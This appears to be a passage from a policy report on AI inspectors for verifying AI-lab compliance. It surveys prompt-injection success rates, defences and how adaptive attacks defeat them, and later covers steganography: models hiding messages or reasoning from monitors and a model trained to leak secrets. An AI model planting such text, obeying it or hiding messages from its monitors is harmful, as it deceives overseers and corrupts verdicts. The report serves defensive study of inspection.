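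File size mattered far more than wording. A 3 MB script contains about three million characters, as many as half a dozen novels. Cloudflare attributes the low detection rate to dilution, with a few malicious lines buried among thousands of lines of legitimate library code. But the models could take in only between 376 KB and 2.8 MB at once, so the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts. No model could have read a file over 3 MB in full, and the shortened versions may sometimes have left out the malicious lines. Cloudflare reports that the models also missed malicious code that did fit, including a routine that sent stolen data out through the messaging service Telegram. The detection rate of 12–18% probably reflects both dilution and shortening, and both matter for inspection. An inspector that opens files one by one doesn't need to shorten them, but it has to choose which ones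 to read.

At more than 1,000 comments, at least two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals. Cloudflare excluded malformed replies from its comparison by share of comments, so the 99% figure covers only replies with a usable verdict. Counting malformed replies as failures would lower that figure.

Every script in the experiment was malicious, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show how many honest scripts the models would have flagged, or whether the models that flagged more scripts were better at recognizing malicious code or just flagged more code of any kind. The researchers also generated their comments automatically and acknowledge that a real attacker might write subtler ones. They tested models hosted by Cloudflare, and other providers may process text differently before and after it passes through the model.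 Detection rates for compliance violations could well be lower, because code that steals data often resembles known malware, while a banned training method may look much like permitted research.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads the code, among other measures. That would have defeated the trick in this experiment but would not have helped with the large files.

### How often planted commands succeed

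For newer models, most of the evidence comes from tests in which an attacker tries to make an agent take a harmful action, and models did poorly in the early tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time through planted material and 7.8% of the time through direct requests. When the organisers tested the models on a selected set of attacks, most models broke nearly all the rules with ten tries.

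The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed used 13 newer models and allowed only planted material. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding scenarios, which come closest to code inspection, the average success rate was 2.51%. These rates include all of the beginners' failed attempts, so they understate what a persistent attacker could do. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

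The researchers consider their rates an upper bound for real single-step attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Most email attackers know less. But a prover that has signed the inspection plan or read the inspector's published code may know nearly as much as the participants did, so its attacks could succeed at rates closer to that bound.

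Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports large improvements on a benchmark built from attacks in these competitions. The security company Gray Swan, which organises the competitions, selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
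|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases, and against most of the others in 24% to 53%. Fable 5.1 did especially well on the kinds of work that an inspector does. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases involving other tools, compared with 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface. However, the coding result partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters passed about half of the coding runs to it.

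Nobody had designed these attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model usually work better on it. A prover would tailor its text to the inspector if it could. New attacks also make a difference. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed some of the test conditions, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

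Other models in use remain much easier to mislead. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, covers several model families. A language model acting as judge classed 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check put the figure at 15.4%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a verifier can't expect an inspector to openly reject a planted command. The inspector may simply ignore it, in which case the verifier gets a correct verdict but doesn't learn that the prover tried to cheat.

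### False statements and altered tasks

Prompt injection tests mostly measure whether a model takes an action its user doesn't want. A model inspecting for compliance can resist every injected command and still reach the wrong verdict if it accepts a false statement in the inspected material as true.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, compared the two kinds of deception in industrial paperwork. They asked five models to produce documents such as hazard summaries, quality-control reports and customs classifications from source material written for the study. In 3,000 trials they added a malicious instruction, either inside a source document or at the end of the user's request. Some instructions were to abandon part of the task, and others were to replace a true fact with a false one. The researchers searched the output for signs that the instruction had worked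 and found them in 65.1% of these trials.

The most robust model in the study, a version of Claude Sonnet, never followed an instruction to override its task, but it accepted false facts in 45% of trials. GPT-4o obeyed override instructions in 30% of trials and accepted false facts in all of them. The researchers suggest that a correction looks routine, since users often tell a model that some detail is wrong. A lab's documentation could present a false fact the same way, in a note saying that an earlier description of a training method was mistaken.

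These figures would be somewhat too high for an inspection, where the prover can't add text to the verifier's own request. Across all the models and kinds of instruction, instructions inside a source document succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% for instructions added to the request. The models were also producing documents, which involves copying facts, whereas an inspector should check them. An inspector can compare a comment with the code beneath it, but claims about the outside world, such as whether an official granted an exemption, are harder to check because nothing in the files can settle them. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, although it is better at resisting planted commands.

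An attacker can also alter the task without telling the model to abandon it. For an inspector, that might mean text that narrows the definition of training code to exclude the banned method. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks of this general type on five models. Without defences, success rates ranged from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. In the public competition, only 1.0% of attempts against Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the higher figure is a reason not to judge an inspector only by how it handles blunt commands. Sonnet 4.5 also completed its assigned task in 89.6% of the attacked runs, so most would have looked normal to anyone who checked only whether the work was done.

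The choice of model therefore involves a conflict between secrecy and reliability. Watson and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model of the kind that Rowstron suggests running inside the sealed region, and the malicious instructions succeeded in 85.5% of trials. A lab could also download such a model and practise attacks on it. The instructions succeeded in 10.7% of trials with the Claude model, but that model runs on its developer's servers, so the lab would have to trust the developer, which may be a competitor, with its files.

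## Defences against prompt injection and what each protects

Most defences against prompt injection restrict an agent's actions, and fewer make its conclusions more reliable. Restricting actions solves much of the problem for someone who asks an AI assistant to summarise her email, because she mainly needs it not to send her files to a stranger and loses little if a planted instruction makes the summary slightly wrong. A verifier mainly needs a correct verdict, which these restrictions don't protect. The inspector in Agentic Witnessing can only read, list and search files and return one of four words, so an attacker gains most by making it return the wrong one.

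The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concentrates on limiting the actions a system can take. In December 2025 David C, one of its technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. He therefore recommended ordinary software limits on what the system can do, whatever the model concludes, and logs detailed enough to reveal attempted attacks. In August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to run autonomous agents in closed-off environments, oversee them and tightly control their access, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

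David C also recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger's email then can't trigger anything the stranger couldn't already do. But an inspector that followed this rule while reading a lab's files could not issue a verdict, because the lab has no right to clear itself. For systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

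### Removing the text that persuades

The simplest way to protect a verdict is to delete misleading text before the model reads it. A parser, an ordinary program that splits code into its grammatical parts, can remove every comment without interpreting any of them, so a comment's wording can't prevent its removal. Cloudflare recommends this and suggests replacing variable names with neutral labels such as "variable1", because a friendly name might sway a model much as a comment does. It also advises asking the model about one specific offence, such as phishing, rather than whether the code is abusive in general.

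Removing comments from the code would delete the claim in the opening case that the verifier's staff had approved the file. But a lab could plant the same claim in error messages, settings or file names, which a parser can't safely delete because the code might stop working. Removing comments also discards useful evidence. Without the comment that identifies an optimiser as one published in 2014, the inspector has to recognise the algorithm from its arithmetic, and honest labs may face more false alarms. A verifier could run the inspection with and without comments and look more closely if the verdict changed, but this would double the computation.

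This defence fails when the rule concerns the text itself. An inspector can't find scam letters in conversation logs or check whether a model's reasoning is readable without reading the text. Rowstron rejects filtering in Agentic Witnessing on similar grounds, because it would make the audit worse.

When a file is too long for the model to read in full, Cloudflare advises that the software shortening it should drop standard library code first and keep the program's own logic. This handles accidental clutter, but a lab that knew this order could disguise its banned method as library code.

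### Training models to ignore planted commands

Developers also train models to continue their task when a file tells them to do something else. This training changes how the model reads the file, so it could protect the model's conclusions as well as its actions. Enough varied attacks are hard to find, however, and a model trained on a fixed collection may learn to resist only those attacks.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained one model to write prompt injections and several others to resist them. In each round, the attacker may alter one permitted item, such as a file or a search result. It tests drafts on the defending model and revises them based on the response. The defender then performs its task with the final version in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender takes the harmful action, and the defender earns one if it resists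 and finishes its task. As each side improves, the other has to find new methods. OpenAI used about as much compute to train the attacker as it did for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent main models, making this the largest safety training run published by then.

OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in a copy of the late-2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. None of the competition's human attacks still worked. The model did less well on especially strong attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that OpenAI had held back from training, where its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed against about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, and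 against 2.94% to 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that its three versions processed. The higher range is the relevant one for inspection, because the prover's text arrives in files. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

The attacks on agents in this work mostly aim at actions, such as sending out private data, running untrusted code or deleting files. Two smaller studies come closer to measuring effects on a model's conclusions. *TRACER* (2026) describes training on school mathematics problems with hostile text added, and counts only whether the final answer is correct. Some of the added text is harmless, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to disregard irrelevant text and includes a test of 680 examples from five classification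 tasks, whose answers resemble verdicts. Models trained this way resisted unfamiliar, adaptive attacks better than models trained with an earlier form of the method.

In both studies the planted text is irrelevant to the right answer, so a model can safely learn to ignore it. An inspector can't safely do the same with a lab's description of its own code, which is often relevant and often true. Training can teach an inspector to disobey commands in a file, but it can't teach the inspector whether a statement in the file is true.

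### What happens when attackers adapt

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers wrote candidate attacks, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and revised the best ones, using both automated methods and human volunteers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some of the 12 defences are designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table covers defences against prompt injection.

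| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
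| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a dummy request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The figures in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attacker also had favourable conditions in these tests, with plenty of computing power and repeated access to the target. A prover with its own copy of the inspector would have both.

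Most of these tests again measured the model's actions, but one targeted its conclusion. A defence called Data Sentinel first gives a model the suspect text with an order to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defence treats the text as hostile. Nasr and colleagues wrote text that passed this check and then made the main model sort messages into spam and normal mail instead of judging their sentiment, as instructed. The text redefined the terms of the task without openly telling the model to abandon it. The model did the attackers' task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence. A prover would want much the same result, with the inspecting model applying the lab's version of a rule as if it were the agreed one.

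Newer models resist fixed attacks far better, but Anthropic found a similar gap in September 2026. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in only 1.0% of cases. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker, on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. This version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Detectors that screen incoming text for injections cut its success rate to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

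All of these successful attacks on undefended Fable 5.1 came from requests that a safety filter had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those worked. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, because the filter did not choose at random which requests to pass on, and Gray Swan generally trains Shade against earlier models, so Shade may never have been trained against Fable 5.1. Verifiers also have reason to check which model read the lab's code, because an inspection service that passes suspicious-looking files to an older model is only as robust on those files as the older model.

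### Isolating the model that reads hostile text

Since no model resists every attack, some designers try to limit what a successful attack can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. A planning model writes a short Python program that fixes the order of the steps, and a separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't influence that order (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

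Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a document and send him the minutes. The planning model receives only the request. Its program passes the document to the quarantined model, stores the returned address, and then calls the email tool. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't carry out a command in the document to delete files, but an injection could still make it return the attacker's address. The software that runs the program therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

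An inspector could use the same design. The planning model would read the rule and write a program that opens every file in the training folder and asks the quarantined model whether the file contains an unapproved optimiser. If the answer is ever yes, the program reports a violation. A comment in the twelfth file could not stop the program from opening the thirteenth, which would protect the inspector from hijacked searches and some forms of dilution. The lab would also have to mislead the model separately about each file that broke the rule. But the inspector would lose some freedom to follow up unexpected clues.

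But the lab may need to disguise only one file, and the labels don't protect against that. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that an injection which reaches the quarantined model can still alter the value the model returns. In the email example, the policy can block minutes from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source. In an inspection, the returned value is the verdict. Every verdict, honest or manipulated, depends on material from the lab, so a policy that rejected values from untrusted sources would reject them all.

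The same distinction applies to encouraging results for browser agents. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September tests covered 110 scenarios, and again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with a full set of safeguards called auto mode. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in seven scenarios. Auto mode combines detectors for incoming text with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. In an inspection, that second program would have no dangerous action to block, because the harm would come from the model wrongly answering "true".

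### Drawing the inspector by lot

The designers of the signed-plan prototype, which runs an open model on steps that both parties have approved, suggest two ways to make the prover's rehearsals less useful. The first is to list several interchangeable models in the plan and let a random process that both sides trust pick one when the inspection starts. Suppose the lab has found text that fools two of five listed models. Its chance of meeting one of those two is 2/5, or 40%. If the verifier has the file read three times, with a fresh draw each time, the chance that the text succeeds every time is

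(2/5)³ = 6.4%.

The lab must have committed to its files before the draw, or it could write its comments to suit the chosen model.

There is some evidence that attacks are specific to their targets. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, and the attacks that beat one model often failed on the other eight. But that attacker always knew which model it faced and could tailor its text. If the verifier picked a model at random, a lab would look for wording that worked on every model in the list, and some attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark do work on several models. The models also need to be about equally robust. If the lab can fool four of five models, a random draw gives it an 80% chance of success, whereas it would fail if the verifier always used the fifth.

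The second suggestion is for each side to place its own injection detector in front of the inspector and keep it secret from the other. Each side then needs to trust only its own detector. Secrecy should help because Nasr and colleagues beat the detectors in their tests with an automated attack that received the detector's decision and confidence score after each attempt. A lab can't get that feedback from a detector it has never seen, though it could practise on public ones and hope that the secret one works similarly.

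A secret detector is also an unknown program reading the lab's files. The designers would therefore let it read but not change anything, and send out only a few bits. Even one bit can leak a secret, because a dishonest verifier could build a detector that raised the alarm whenever the code used a technique the verifier was curious about. The lab would have trouble telling this from ordinary oversensitivity.

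Honest labs will sometimes trigger a detector, so the design includes appeals. The lab could correct the small detail that caused the alarm, such as a typing error, and run the check again, or it could propose a second question whose answer would clear it. A public ledger would record each rejection and appeal, which would reveal whether a lab kept submitting slightly altered files until one passed. If a network tap has already recorded the hashes of the lab's logs, the lab can only propose a second question, because any correction to the logs would stop them from matching those hashes.

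### An open inspector or a secret one

Both suggestions try to avoid a dilemma about the inspector's weights. If the model is open, the lab and the verifier can each examine it, test it on sample cases and confirm that the sealed hardware is running that exact model, but the lab can also practise prompt injections against it. If the verifier keeps the weights secret, the lab can't practise, but it has to submit its most valuable files to a model that its rival has chosen and perhaps trained.

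Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrote much more effective injections when it could test drafts on the target first. Without access to the target, it did about as well as human attackers. They also set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised in a simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. Its successful message used false details to appear to come from a trusted administrator. A lab with a copy of the inspector could test a false approval notice in the same way and submit it only once it worked reliably.

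Keeping the inspecting model secret also creates a risk that its verdicts are rigged. A limit of a few bits per answer stops the model from copying out the lab's code, but doesn't make its verdicts fair. A hostile state could train its model to report false violations at the other side's labs when this is politically useful, and the accused lab would have no way to examine the model. The verifier could commit to a hash of the model before the inspection and hand the model over afterwards, so that the lab could test it for rigged behaviour. The verifier would then need a new secret model for the next inspection.

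A commercial model falls between the two. Its weights are secret, but anyone with an account can send it text, and GPT-Red needed only that kind of access. Rowstron's prototype makes things even easier for the prover by letting it choose which outside model the inspector uses and supply the account key. The prover could try its comments on several commercial models and choose the one that accepted them. The verifier should choose the model instead, or leave the choice to a random draw.

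For a contest between states, the most workable arrangement may be to put a secret detector in front of an open inspector. Both sides could then examine the model that interprets the code. The lab would have to take the detector on trust, but the detector could output only whether it had found something suspicious.

### Evidence that nobody may open

Rowstron accepts that a planted instruction may succeed and relies on the record it leaves. The prover fixes its files before the audit and countersigns the hash chain, so if it gets a clean verdict by injection, it has also signed the evidence against itself. That evidence could expose it later, but Rowstron believes a cheating prover would probably be caught during the audit, partly because the verifier can include questions designed to uncover planted text.

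Rowstron concedes that a lab may obtain a clean verdict it doesn't deserve, and leaves the remedy to legal action if suspicion arises later. This remedy depends on someone becoming suspicious, but a successful injection gives the verifier the answer it would expect from an honest lab. The verifier can't check the files, which stay with the lab, or read the log of the inspector's reasoning, which only the lab can decrypt. It can ask the inspector whether any file contains text addressed to an AI system, but that text could also make the inspector answer falsely. Rowstron considers this arrangement acceptable for many uses, which seems right for a commercial contract that a court can enforce. But no court could easily force a government accused by a rival state to open its files.

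How well the record deters cheating depends on how often somebody reads it. Suppose a lab gains G from an undetected violation and loses P if the verifier discovers it, and let q be the chance that someone examines the record and recognises the planted text. Cheating pays on average as long as

(1 − q) × G > q × P,

which is the same as q < G / (G + P). If discovery would cost the lab nine times what it stood to gain, q must be at least 10% to remove the temptation. A signature that nobody checks leaves q near zero, however strong the cryptography. The agreement would therefore need to schedule second examinations of some clean verdicts, chosen at random, and require the lab to open the records in a sealed environment when its number comes up.

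David C's advice to watch for failed attempts adds little here. He reasons that attackers usually have to refine an attack on the live system, so their early failures will show up in the logs. But if a lab has rehearsed on its own copy of the system, its early failures happened there and won't appear in the live system's logs.

### Reading old records with later models

A later model can carry out many of those second examinations. This also eases the dilemma over weights, because a lab can't test its files against a model that doesn't exist yet. If the verifier used a fully open inspector released two years after the lab committed to its files, the lab would have had to guess what that model would detect.

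Results so far suggest that attacks work less well on newer models. GPT-5.6 resisted human attacks from late 2025 that were less than a year old. Attacks from GPT-Red's training also worked up to nearly twice as often on early GPT-5 models as on later ones. Some old attacks still work, however. Anthropic's browser tests used attacks that professional testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. In tests of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 10 of the 110 scenarios, although older models that stepped in for Fable 5.1 accounted for most of the successes. A prover that planted text today would therefore face a good chance of exposure later, though exposure would not be certain.

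False statements may remain effective as attacks for longer than injected commands. Resistance to this kind of deception doesn't necessarily improve with each release, as Fable 5.1's handling of claimed authorisations showed. A verifier can check such claims against its own records without a newer model, provided that the inspection process passes the claims to the people who keep those records.

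Second examinations can also go wrong for honest labs. A newer inspector may apply the rule more strictly than the original inspector did, and thousands of old verdicts could change at once. The newer inspector also has to judge the code by what researchers had published when the lab wrote it. If the whole field adopted a banned optimiser two years later, a model trained after that might mistake the lab's early version for a standard method and clear it.

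## How a trained system could hide messages in ordinary output

An inspector agent that ignored every planted command and checked every claim could still approve a log that contains a secret message. The standard model of this is the prisoners' problem, from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. Every letter between them passes through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

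Unlike steganography, encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view. Alice and Bob can combine the two by encrypting the plan and then hiding the result. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) assume that the warden knows the general method, so the prisoners' safety depends on a secret key they share. In an inspection, Alice is the lab's model, Bob is a confederate who reads its answers, and the warden is the inspector agent.

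### The missile silos behind the prisoners

Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which helped design equipment for verifying nuclear treaties. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the prisoners were a "ruse" to interest academics in a problem from that work, which was classified at the time.

Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Each message would carry a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could also carry hidden information. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Soviets were to build the module that produced the signatures, so they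 could have designed it to reveal a missile's location.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example of hiding one bit in a message that a host country inspects. The host decrypts each outgoing message with a key it has received in advance, and finds exactly the agreed text. The sender secretly holds two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. A receiver who knows both keys can work out which one the sender used, so the choice of key carries the hidden bit. The host can't find this bit by reading the message.

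Identifying one silo out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The first hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, enough to narrow 1,000 silos down to about 250. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits.

Some details of the story are uncertain. A reader of the ScienceBlogs post doubted that the missiles were Minutemen, and the 1985 paper links the problem to verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The plan for the silos was dropped because of its cost, not the flaw.

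In the silo case, the verifier could have cheated, since its equipment would have been on the prover's territory. An AI inspection could have the same weakness. Agentic Witnessing limits the answers in a session to 80 bits, but the inspector also signs a certificate for each answer. If someone had rigged the signing program or the chip it ran on, the signatures could carry more secret information than the answers. The rest of this section concerns a prover that hides messages from the verifier.

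### How well a message is hidden

The warden can only compare the prisoners' letters with those that innocent prisoners would write. To make this comparison exact, let P_cover be the probability distribution of innocent texts and P_stego the distribution of texts with hidden messages. The relative entropy, or divergence, between them is

D(P_cover ‖ P_stego) = Σₓ P_cover(x) × log₂ [P_cover(x) / P_stego(x)].

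The double bar separates the two distributions. The sum runs over every possible text x and equals zero only if the distributions are identical. A hiding method is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε.

This number limits what any detector can achieve. Take a detector that never raises a false alarm. It stays silent on every innocent text, and also on some share β of the texts with hidden messages. Reducing a text to "alarm" or "silence" can't reveal more than the full text does, so the divergence between the detector's outputs, which is log₂(1/β), can't exceed ε. Therefore

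β ≥ 2^(−ε).

The detector misses at least 93% of the hidden messages if ε is 0.1, and at least half if ε is 1. If ε is 0, no detector does better than chance, however much computing power it has.

Heavy use weakens the protection because the divergences of independent texts add up. A hundred answers, each with ε = 0.1, have a total divergence of 10, so someone who examines them together might miss as few as 0.1% of such batches.

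The prisoners also have to match the habits of an innocent writer. Suppose Alice hides one bit in each choice between "big" and "large". The bits of an encrypted message look like coin tosses, so she will write each word about half the time. If an innocent Alice would do the same, the divergence is zero. But if she would normally write "big" 90% of the time, each choice adds

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

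of divergence. After 50 choices the total is about 26.5, and the guaranteed share of missed messages falls to roughly one in a hundred million. The warden only needs to notice that "large" turns up 25 times instead of 5.

Computer programs can hide messages in text while preserving a language model's word probabilities. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that detectors trained to recognise the output of one such program were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Three human judges also struggled to tell 250 ordinary texts from 250 with hidden messages.

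The measure is harder to apply to an AI model's written reasoning, because nobody has a trusted sample of reasoning without hidden messages to compare it with. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting such a sample would require already knowing which texts contain hidden messages.

### How much ordinary text can carry

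Suppose a model's answers offer one free choice between two equally good words every 20 tokens. Each choice can carry one bit, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry

1,000 / 20 = 50 bits.

At one bit per 20 tokens, a 256-bit encryption key would need 5,120 tokens, or a little over five such answers. If a model that isn't hiding messages would choose one word 90% of the time, the sender can stay hidden by keeping to that ratio. Each choice then carries at most about 0.47 bits, which is its entropy (a measure of how unpredictable it is), and the key needs about 10,900 tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly report how much of the available entropy a method uses, because this allows fair comparison of methods run on different language models.

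A small amount of text is enough to leak an idea, and one page may be enough to describe a new training method. A page of 2,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, contains 16,000 bits. At 50 hidden bits per answer, an accomplice could collect it by asking the lab's public model 320 ordinary questions. This method would be far too slow for stealing the model itself. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so the transfer would take nearly 90 years even if the service wrote a million answers a day and the accomplice could read them all.

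Capacity also depends on the kind of text. The writer of a poem or travel guide can choose among many words, while a table of measurements leaves almost no choice. Code has to work, but its author can still choose variable names and the order of many lines.

### Passing on a message and reasoning in secret

Even when an answer has room for a hidden message, the model must be able to encode the message while writing a passable answer. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), by Zolkowski and colleagues, found that leading models could pass on hidden messages. They did much worse at hidden reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step in text that appears to be about something else. At best, they kept track of a single on-or-off value through a few changes.

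This account of the 2025 study comes from *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* by Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), which compares hidden messaging with hidden reasoning. In one of its tasks, a model answers an ordinary question while encoding, in the surface form of the answer, whether an imaginary switch is on or off after each of a series of instructions. The prompt supplies these values in the hidden messaging version, while the model has to work them out itself in the hidden reasoning version. Another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the answer and rates how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10.

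Schulz and colleagues tried teaching these skills through written instructions with a few examples, reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on correctly worked answers. Most of their codes work in almost any text. They also tried a packing puzzle, in which the model proposes several ways to fill a bag and keeps the best. The proposals are supposed to be arbitrary, so the model can use them to record its hidden working without making the answer worse.

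| Method of teaching | Hidden messaging in ordinary answers | Hidden reasoning in ordinary answers | Hidden reasoning in the packing puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Several of eight models were both accurate and inconspicuous | Almost none were both | GPT-5.5 succeeded, alone among nine models |
| Reinforcement learning | Near-perfect after about 100 training steps | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, where guessing gives 50% | 100% correct after about 20 steps |
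| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 95% correct after 300 to 2,100 steps | 95% correct after 900 to 10,200 steps in six of 11 cases, and not reached in the other five | Learned much faster than in ordinary answers |

In the failed attempts, the models typically recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed those early values internally and merely wrote them down. Real hidden reasoning would require a model to read back what it had encoded and use it for the next step.

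GPT-5.5 appears to have done this in the packing puzzle. It recorded all 24 values correctly and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working. In separate tests, the researchers changed one value in the hidden working of models they had trained. After the first few steps, none of the models returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, which suggests they were relying on the hidden text.

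The same models easily learned to reason in an undisguised code and to hide values they had been given, but combining the two skills was much harder. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this is because, for each new token, a model has to decode the last value, update it, encode the result and also continue a sensible answer. In the packing puzzle, the model doesn't have to think about anything else when it chooses the tokens that carry the code. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, hidden reasoning will be easiest in text full of arbitrary choices. They give variable names in the records of AI agents as an example, and many inspectors will have to read program code.

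These results suggest that a treaty rule requiring models to reason in readable text is easier to enforce, at least for now, because hidden reasoning is difficult for models. That difficulty doesn't stop a lab from smuggling out finished research, which requires only hidden messaging, a skill models learn readily.

The experiments probably overstate what models would do on their own, since the researchers explicitly taught them to hide things and kept the hidden problems simple. But the experiments may understate what the strongest models could learn with training, because Schulz and colleagues had the resources for reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models and tested leading models with instructions alone. In settings where only some models learned to reason secretly, the more capable ones did.

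### A model trained to leak secrets

People use the phrase "adversarially trained" for two situations. In one, a dishonest developer deliberately trains a model to hide messages. In the other, a developer trains a model against an inspector, lowering the model's reward each time the inspector flags its output. The model may then learn to hide things that nobody asked it to hide.

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) demonstrated that a model can be deliberately trained to hide messages. In their scenario, a criminal publishes a useful model for tasks such as answering emails. A company runs it on confidential documents, and the model hides secrets from those documents in the wording of its replies, so the criminal can get the secrets just by reading the replies.

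The researchers fine-tuned two open eight-billion-weight models, Llama and Ministral, on about 405,000 examples each. In each example, a secret of four lowercase letters came before an ordinary request, and the target answer encoded the secret in its choice of tokens, at one bit per token. Four letters take 32 bits in a standard text encoding.

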